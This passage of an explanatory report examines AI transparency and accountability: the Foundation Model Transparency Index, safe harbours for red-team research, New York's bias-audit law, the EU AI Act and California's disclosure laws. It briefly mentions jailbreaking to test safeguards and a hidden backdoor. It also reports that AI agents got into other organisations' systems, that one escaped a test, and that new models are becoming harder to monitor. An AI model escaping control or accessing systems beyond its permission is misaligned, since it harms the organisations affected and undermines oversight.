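Lawsuits also give companies a reason to keep quiet about their data. Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion in 2025. For computing power, the usual reason is trade secrecy. Google told the researchers that the amount of computation, combined with a model's architecture and a summary of its data, could reveal its approach to competitors and help attackers. For 27 indicators, Anthropic gave a general answer about proprietary information.

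IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, so disclosure on this scale is possible. But IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and it sells to businesses that want to know where a model's data came from. A company whose lead depends on a far more expensive training run has more to lose by explaining it. Wan and colleagues found that developers said least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. They do not expect market forces to fix many of these gaps, which is an argument for requiring some disclosures by law, as California does.

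### Does the index reward paperwork?

A group of open-model developers criticised the index within days of its launch. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that it really measures how well a company has documented a commercial product. EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, also published the critique. Lambert defined transparency as "openness in good faith".

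The 2025 scores partly support the critics. DeepSeek, which lets anyone download the weights of its R1 model, scored 32, while Writer, which keeps its weights private, scored 72. Releasing the weights earns one point, the same as publishing the terms of use, although it allows outsiders to run white-box tests that no document can replace. But outsiders cannot learn from R1's weights what data DeepSeek used or which risks it tested for. Wan and colleagues reply that they set out to measure public information, which is different from public weights. Developers of open models still scored higher on average.

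The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index concedes part of the complaint about paperwork. Earlier editions gave points for useless answers, such as saying that a language model was capable of "text generation". The 2025 edition asks which abilities the company specifically trained for, and a company that says outsiders can reproduce its tests must publish the code and prompts.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers had to compile. Open companies may be more willing to take part, or the researchers may miss things when they search by themselves. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as weights or a log of changes. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. So the companies that took part seem somewhat more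 open, but by much less than the total scores suggest.

The objection about safety is correct, though limited. A company earns the point for publishing its risk tests whether the results are good or bad, and a dangerous model with thorough documentation would outrank a safe one with none. The researchers also score what companies state without confirming it from the inside. Wan and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they describe transparency as a means to other goals. A high score is best read as a sign that outsiders have plenty to check. The index itself also warrants checking, because Stanford's AI centres have partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers disclose these ties, say they did not affect the results, and publish the reports behind every score.

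Some information that companies withhold from the public may now go to governments or selected partners. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices*, which reviewed 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. Partnership on AI argues that this makes public reporting more important, because people outside those arrangements cannot assess information they don't receive.

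### Testing without permission

Testing a company's product can carry much more legal risk than reading its documents. Buolamwini and Gebru kept fairly close to ordinary use of the services. An auditor who goes further may break the terms of service, and possibly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

Useful safety research on chatbots often requires breaking the terms of service. To find out whether a model would help with a serious crime, a researcher has to try to get past its safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) says leading companies' terms prohibit such research, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection. Evaluators such as METR avoid the problem by getting the company's permission,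 but then the company chooses who tests its models.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research in the public interest, as long as the researchers follow established rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to close researchers' accounts for doing such research.

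Both promises depend on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic already offered some legal protection in 2024, but kept that decision for themselves. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change, since a company could withdraw the protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. But a researcher probing for dangerous answers looks much like a criminal doing the same, and a company that must wait for an outside ruling before closing an account may leave an attacker online. This is a better argument against the technical promise than against the legal one, because a lawsuit can wait until someone independent has looked at the facts.

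Companies have since offered outsiders other kinds of help more readily than a safe harbour. By 2025, five of the thirteen companies in the index, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, disclosed that they gave researchers free credits to use their models. OpenAI published detailed terms for a bug bounty, which pays people who report certain flaws. Credits and bounties make research cheaper, but they don't protect researchers whose tests fall outside the company's rules.

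One of the 2025 index's seven indicators on monitoring after release is whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. IBM earned all seven points, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none, so none of those four had published a policy that satisfied the researchers. IBM's point shows only that it disclosed a policy, not that anyone outside IBM would decide whether an evaluator had acted in good faith.

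## New York City's law on published bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law was meant to prevent employers from opting out of disclosure, as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia did by declining to take part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

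### What employers must do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". These use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which wrote the detailed rules and enforces them, gave "substantially assists or replaces" a narrow meaning. A law firm's briefing, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), lists the three uses that count:

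- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion it had reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the result, but the employer pays the fee, which can also bias the audit. Most employers lease their tools from software vendors, and the law places no duties on vendors, so the auditor often can't see the model's internals or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

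Once a year the employer has to post a summary of the latest audit on its website. It also has to tell candidates that it uses a tool, what the tool assesses and how to request a different process. It doesn't have to grant the request unless another law requires it to, for example because the candidate has a disability.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means a tool, a job advertisement or an applicant. If an employer commits only one violation a day, the cheapest reading, ignoring the law for a year would cost it at most $547,500.

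### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose a tool passes 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants to the next round. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

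Under the "four-fifths rule", US employers and regulators customarily treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The women in the example would need a selection rate of at least 32% to meet the rule. It is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, and a ratio above or below 0.8 does not by itself prove whether discrimination occurred.

Local Law 144 sets no passing score. Employers must post their tool's ratio whether it is high or low, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 can keep using it without breaking this law as long as it posts the figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) or a rejected applicant could use a low published ratio as evidence. A discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines, which gives an employer with a bad result a financial reason to hide it.

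Many tools score applicants but don't select them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

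Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios from so few people are unreliable. Most of the omitted figures concern indigenous groups. The law also doesn't require audits to cover age, although the EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, involved software that automatically rejected older applicants.

### Looking for the audits

In late 2023, 155 student investigators tried to find out how many employers had complied. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports the results. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a longer list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. After an hour's training, the students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and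 invited employers to correct mistakes.

Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. The share that had posted an audit was only slightly higher among the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, at 14.

These figures probably miss some employers that complied. The students did not apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. They also found the search difficult, clicking through an average of 17 pages to look for a notice and 19 to look for an audit. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and employers of shop or warehouse staff may behave differently.

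The low count does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use a hiring tool, or may use one in a way the rules don't cover. Others may be waiting for an auditor, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided not to publish a bad audit. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from outside, so they don't know how many of the 373 should have complied. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Researchers also can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

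Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing business said in interviews for a companion study that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below that threshold. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down. It did not answer the researchers' questions, but it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

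Selective publication would explain this pattern well, although *Null Compliance* does not treat it as proven. Employers with good tools may also have been more willing to comply, and some of the measurements may be wrong.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The employer first decides whether its tool is covered, and the law gives nobody a formal way to challenge that decision. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, emailed employers on the researchers' behalf and received 26 replies. In 23 of them, the employer said the law did not apply to it.

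Some of those employers were surely right. But the three-part definition makes it easy to stay outside the law, because coverage depends on how much the employer relies on the tool. For example, two companies might lease the same résumé-scoring software. The first weights the score at 40% in its decisions and an interview and a work sample at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the score at 30% and the other two at 35% each, so it does not, even if the software treats applicants identically at both companies. An applicant with a low score cannot tell which company needs an audit.

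A company can even decide this after the fact, since recruiters rarely record how much weight they gave a tool's score. One employer in the study posted an audit under a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not cover the tool. Some others posted statements that they did not rely solely on such tools, which alone does not exempt them from the law.

There is a reasonable case for giving employers some discretion, since regulators commonly let companies decide whether a rule applies to them and a city agency can't inspect every recruiter's software. A definition that covered every spreadsheet formula would make small employers pay for audits of trivial tools. But companies that classify themselves normally face a risk that somebody will check. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, told the human-resources association SHRM that the law was "absolutely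 toothless" and that the low numbers were unsurprising given such wide discretion.

At least one employer told the researchers that it had responded to the law by not using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. It is unclear whether its applicants are better or worse off, because no law requires employers to publish information about bias among human recruiters.

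### The Comptroller checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The state auditors interviewed city officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's hotline. They also repeated one of the department's reviews, which covered 32 companies.

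The department had found one problem among the 32. The state auditors found at least 17 potential violations, according to both DLA Piper and Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. These concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the independence of the auditors, and whether employers had posted the results properly. City staff had not used the department's enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help, so they may well have missed problems that a more careful review would have caught. The 17 remain potential violations, though, because the department did not agree to investigate them fully.

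Timko and Schmidt, whose consulting firm sells bias audits, also explain that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified them as employers with published audits. The state auditors therefore drew their count from companies that had at least tried to comply, and it doesn't show how many covered employers had posted nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls never reached the department, and one test caller was told to complain to the employer. A better hotline would help, but applicants can only report violations they suspect, and most don't know whether software scored them or how much the score counted.

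The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. With so few complaints getting through, the lack of evidence isn't very reassuring. *Null Compliance* had said the department had no power to investigate on its own initiative. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the state auditors concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

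The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Those two steps would have had the best chance of reaching employers that had decided the law did not apply to them.

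### What has changed since

Enforcement still seemed quiet in August 2026, when Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers that this did not mean they were safe. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, tells clients to expect more aggressive enforcement under Levine, with more money and staff. The alert concerns the department's work in general, and law firms have some interest in worrying their clients. But The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy also stresses using existing laws.

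New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also calls for a study and public report on how automated employment decision tools and other algorithms affect employees. The report could fill part of the gap the students found if the city can get information from employers that have posted nothing. Neither the study nor stricter enforcement changes the three-part definition.

### Did public audits fail?

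Critics of public audits can cite problems with the ones that employers posted. Applicants struggled to find them, and the researchers judged that none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Five of the 18 duplicated another employer's report, although each employer is supposed to publish its own. The state auditors also doubted the quality of some of the audits they read. Better enforcement might fix the duplicates and the sloppy methods, but a table of impact ratios would still be of little use to someone applying for 50 jobs.

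The low number of audits is much weaker evidence against them, because employers had so much say over whether to have one. Gender Shades gave Microsoft, IBM and Face++ no such choice, and reported the bad results along with the good ones. In New York, an employer could describe its tool as a minor factor in its decisions, or keep an unfavourable audit private and accept a small risk of a fine. New York's experience is stronger evidence against letting companies decide whether the law covers them than against publishing audits.

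Publication was still part of the problem, because it gave employers a reason to avoid the law. Promising not to use a published audit against the employer would remove that reason, but it would also take a remedy away from people who had suffered discrimination. A more modest change would require every employer that scores or ranks applicants, including those that claim an exemption, to file a short statement with the city. Researchers could then count the exemptions, and the department could check a sample. Honest employers would have more paperwork, and some employers would still lie, but it is easier to pursue an employer for a false statement than for saying nothing.

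Other states have moved away from mandatory audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI. Connecticut's new law, which applies to hiring tools from October 2027, requires detailed notices but no bias audit. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, courts there may consider an employer's own bias testing when judging a discrimination claim, so employers will have a reason to test even if nobody else sees the results. The duty to notify depends on whether a tool's output was a "substantial factor" in the decision, and employers will again judge that first.

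## The EU AI Act: self-certification with a regulator behind it

Employers in New York could decide, without telling anyone, that the bias-audit law did not cover them, but a company that makes a similar decision about its product under the European Union's AI Act has to record it in an EU database. The Act became law in 2024 and covers far more than hiring software. Companies assess most products themselves, approved outsiders check a few, regulators can demand the evidence, and the public can read a small part of it.

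### Who checks a high-risk system

Most of the Act's product rules apply to "high-risk" systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows two groups of these systems. The first is AI used as a safety component in a product such as a medical device. This AI goes through the checks already required by law for that product. The second is AI put to listed uses in eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, hiring, policing and migration.

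Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it and markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 43, providers in seven of the eight areas assess their own systems, a procedure the Act calls internal control. Only a biometric system might need assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.

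Lawmakers explained in the Act's 2024 preamble that they were limiting outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had gained their experience in product safety and the listed systems carried a different kind of risk. Someone who can certify a lift may know little about testing whether software discriminates against job applicants. This is an argument about a shortage of competent assessors, not about whether companies judge themselves reliably. The Act lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas later, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies could handle the extra load.

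### A hiring tool and a face-recognition system

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under internal control, the company carries out three checks itself, and no outsider has to review any of them. It verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for design, testing and monitoring, meets the Act's requirements. It checks its technical documentation to see whether the tool complies. Then it confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

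The company then signs a declaration of conformity "under the sole responsibility of the provider", adds the CE mark and registers the tool. Anyone can look up the entry, which includes the tool's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. The test results stay in the technical documentation, which must cover accuracy for particular groups and possible discriminatory effects. A European applicant can therefore see that the maker vouches for the tool, but cannot see the kind of figure that New York employers are supposed to post.

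Regulators can get that figure, and national bodies that enforce discrimination law can get it by asking the regulator for the documents. If the documents aren't enough, these bodies can ask the regulator to organise a test of the tool.

A company that sells software for identifying people in a crowd by their faces may also choose internal control if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, which are detailed technical rules written by European standards organisations. If the standards do not exist yet, or the company has followed only part of them, it must follow a stricter procedure and use a notified body.

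The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the company's training and testing data. It can demand more tests, and run its own if the company's are not good enough. It can access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after exhausting every other reasonable means of checking the system. This restriction protects trade secrets, but it would also make a hidden fault like the loan-approval backdoor in Goldwasser and colleagues' example hard to catch, because black-box tests would give the notified body no reason to request access.

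If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years and carries out periodic audits. If the system fails, the body has to explain why and inform the other notified bodies. Companies choose and pay their assessors, as New York employers do, but a rejected company can't go to another notified body without that body knowing about the refusal.

When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public regulator replaces the notified body. Entries for these systems go into a non-public section of the database. A police face-recognition system may therefore get a tougher outside check than a hiring tool, but the people it identifies can read less about it.

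### Companies that decide they are exempt

A system in one of the eight areas escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. It also has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
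- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that puts résumés into a common format would probably be exempt from the high-risk rules, but software that ranks applicants almost certainly would not. The Act always treats a system as high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics. The vendor of such a system cannot avoid the rules by arguing, as New York employers could, that the score is only a minor factor in the decision.

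The provider still makes the decision itself, and nobody has to approve that decision before the product goes on sale. The provider must document its assessment, register the system and give the assessment to a national authority that asks for it. Under the original Act, the public register entry also had to name the condition the provider relied on and summarise its reasons.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration. The final amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, kept it as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it deleted the summary of reasons and the list of countries where the company sells the system. A reader will see that a company claimed its product does a narrow procedural task, but not the company's reasons for the claim.

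The saving looks small, since the company has to document its reasons anyway. Researchers will be able to count exemptions, which the students in New York could not do, but will find it harder to spot the implausible ones. That task will fall to national authorities with enough staff to request the full assessments. Companies also had little official advice on which systems are exempt. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026, but they were still a draft in July, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, an alert from the law firm Paul Weiss.

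The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the eight listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. These are fair reasons for a delay, because a biometrics company might otherwise have needed a certificate that no approved body was ready to issue.

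The treatment of older products is harder to defend. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers for years without a conformity assessment. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for that long, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. There is no evidence yet on how honestly companies will certify their own high-risk systems, because none has had to.

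### What developers of general-purpose models hand over

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models. A developer must notify the office within two weeks once a model's training passes 10^25 calculations, the point at which the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk". The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument, whereas the vendor of a hiring tool decides for itself whether its tool is an exception.

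Most large developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission and finished in July 2025. Its three chapters deal with transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. Companies that stay out have to meet the same duties in another way, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, points out. (Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such companies in the EU.)

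| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training and testing | All of it, on request | Nothing |
| Safety framework, on how the company assesses and limits severe risks | The full text | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| Model report, on the risks of a particular model | The full text | A summary, on the same condition |
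| Summary of the training data | The published version | The published version |

The Code lets companies omit from the public summaries anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such summary and also serves as the company's framework under a Californian law. It describes three tiers of danger for several kinds of risk. OpenAI says it will consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and will update one sooner if, for example, a serious incident undermines its conclusion that the risks are acceptable.

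Besides running their own tests, signatories must let qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks before release. The Code allows two exceptions. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also skip it if it searched early enough and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

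Both exceptions are sensible, given how few evaluators there are and how often companies update their models. But the company is the first to judge whether either applies. OpenAI's summary says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. This could be loose wording, and the full framework could contain a firmer commitment. Unlike outsiders, the AI Office can compare the two documents.

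### The AI Office starts asking questions

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said that it could even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Omnibus added powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. For those products, officials may enter the company's EU offices, copy its records and question its staff.

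The AI Office began with letters. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, and developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models from theft
- how much access they give outside evaluators
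- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of released models

If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

Virkkunen spoke about the requests again in October, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other organisations' systems during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the two companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act's coverage is open to dispute because it excludes pre-market testing of models, and OpenAI's agent had escaped from a test.

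The Commission contacted both companies again in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

A regulator can put more pressure on a company than an invited reviewer can. METR could recommend that OpenAI disclose its danger thresholds, and OpenAI could decline. The Commission can keep asking and eventually impose a fine. But the public has so far learned almost nothing about the companies' safety practices from the Commission's requests.

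### Does a regulator's access make publication less necessary?

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and everyone else involved to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary to assess a risk or use their powers, and they must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings, and the duty of confidentiality does not apply where EU law permits people to disclose trade secrets, such as to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

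Reporting confidentially to a regulator has advantages over publication. A company can give the AI Office details that would help an attacker or a competitor if published, and still keep its trade secrets. Publication also exposes bad results to potential plaintiffs, which was part of the problem in New York, so a company has less reason to hide them from a regulator bound to confidentiality. The AI Office can hire specialists, check the claims and order changes, while most people could do little with a long technical report on a model.

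All of this depends on the regulator doing its job, which outsiders can't easily check. In New York, it took state auditors to show how much the city's own enforcement department might have missed. If the AI Office overlooked a weakness in a model report, researchers couldn't point it out because they wouldn't have the report. Deleting the data afterwards protects the company but leaves less evidence for anyone who later reviews the regulator's work.

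The AI Office may not have the means to check much either. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three safety organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. These groups have long wanted stricter rules, but EU lawmakers seem to share some of their concern, since under the Omnibus the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", subject to the budget.

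The rule on training data suggests that publication can help a regulator. Developers have to publish a summary of the data they used, so anyone can see when a summary is missing or lacks detail. Euractiv found that many had published only sketchy information or none. The Commission then wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that had not published the summary. By contrast, only the AI Office would know if a company sent it a model report with little detail.

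The AI Office could publish more about its own work without exposing any company's secrets. The Omnibus requires it to publish its final decisions about AI products, including the names of the companies and any penalties, but not its requests for information. Virkkunen would not tell Euractiv which companies had received the first requests. The office could also publish each year how many model reports it had received, how many models it had tested itself and how many companies had failed to answer its requests. This would let outsiders judge how closely it was checking companies.

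## California's disclosure laws and xAI's trade-secret lawsuit

California, like the European Union, requires AI developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. Its law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block it three days earlier, arguing that the state was forcing it to give away trade secrets. A second Californian law, SB 53, covers catastrophic risks and lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

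### What AB 2013 asks for

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) and offers it to Californians, even for free. It covers systems released since January 2022 and has no exemption for small companies or open weights. The developer must post the summary on its own website, and must do so before each new release or substantial update. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) goes through the law's twelve topics, which include:

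- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the kinds of data and roughly how much of each dataset there is
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes copyrighted material
- whether it includes personal information
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected it and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which is data that a computer generated

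The law exempts a few kinds of systems, such as those that only operate aircraft, but it has no exemption for trade secrets. It also doesn't define "high-level summary", so a developer can't be sure whether "licensed books" is enough or whether it has to name the publisher. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup points out that a developer might claim to comply by publishing a single list of sources for all its datasets. If it had bought many of them through a data broker, readers would learn very little. The firm says this reading arguably conflicts with the law's text and purpose.

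AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's general unfair competition law. As of January 2026, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcing AB 2013, according to Sokhansanj's commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026).

### When forced disclosure takes property

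The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. xAI says that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets in this way. The leading precedent is the Supreme Court's 1984 pesticide case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co*.

Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell a pesticide. It had spent more than $23.6 million producing this data. A 1978 law let the EPA use the data to assess a competitor's application and disclose much of it to the public. Monsanto sued to stop both.

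The Court held that trade secrets count as property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as property, as Missouri's did. It then asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning it had invested in the data with good reason to think the EPA would keep them confidential. The answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data, because Congress had changed the rules twice.

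| When Monsanto submitted the data | The law at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No rule on disclosing safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not disclose trade secrets | Yes, if Monsanto had marked the data as secret and did not get adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could disclose most safety data | No |

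In the last period, Monsanto knew the terms and still chose to apply. The Court said that a company which accepts such terms in return for permission to sell can hardly call the result a taking, provided the terms are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. In the earliest period, nobody had promised Monsanto secrecy. A general law punished officials for leaking trade secrets, but it was not such a promise. Pesticides had long worried the public, so the company should have realised that the government might decide to disclose the data.

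Even for the middle period, the Court would not stop the EPA from using or disclosing the data, because Monsanto could seek compensation from the federal government afterwards. That reasoning is a problem for xAI, which wants a court to block AB 2013. But the compensation law in Monsanto's case covers only claims against the federal government, so the ruling doesn't settle what xAI could recover from California.

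### Is a summary of training data a trade secret?

xAI has to show that AB 2013 would make it reveal something that qualifies as a trade secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that it can. Suppose xAI has invented a way of filtering data that lets it train a particular ability more cheaply. It could tell the public that it filters its data without describing the filter. A rival can copy a recipe, but can do much less with the fact that there is one.

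xAI's trade-secret claim is harder to dismiss when it concerns the names of data sources. xAI says that its secret lies in its choice of datasets and how it uses them. In its appeal, it argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible if the summary names an unusual archive that xAI has licensed, because a rival could then ask for the same licence, but not for an entry such as "public internet data".

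If the summary does expose a secret, the next question is what xAI could reasonably have expected. The company started in 2023, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024. Data that xAI has gathered since then resembles the data Monsanto submitted after 1978, because xAI knew the conditions for offering Grok in California. Data from xAI's first year or so is closest to Monsanto's earliest submissions, made when the law did not address disclosure.

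Unlike Monsanto, xAI had not given its data to a government agency. It also can't undo the release of its older models in California. Hattingh and Sokhansanj both think the law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI's case.

California argued that xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny", even though generative AI is new. In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a related Supreme Court case, xAI replies that no trade secret would be safe if such an expectation were enough. xAI has a point, because almost every new industry can expect some regulation. Its use of the Monsanto case is weaker. xAI stresses that pesticide makers could still expect secrecy after decades of regulation, but the Court accepted that expectation only for the years when a statute promised them secrecy. xAI had no such promise about summaries of its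 training data.

To decide whether a law amounts to a taking, courts usually weigh the company's expectations and economic loss against the law's public purpose. xAI argues that forced publication of a trade secret should automatically count as a taking, because publishing a secret destroys it, which is as bad as seizing it. Hattingh knows of no company that has won this argument for a trade secret. In a 2002 case that xAI cites, a federal appeals court sided with tobacco companies that didn't want to disclose their ingredients, and one judge favoured the automatic rule. However, a list of ingredients is closer to a recipe than a list of broad data sources is.

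### Can the state make a company speak?

xAI's other main claim rests on the First Amendment, which protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. The result will depend largely on which of three tests the judges choose.

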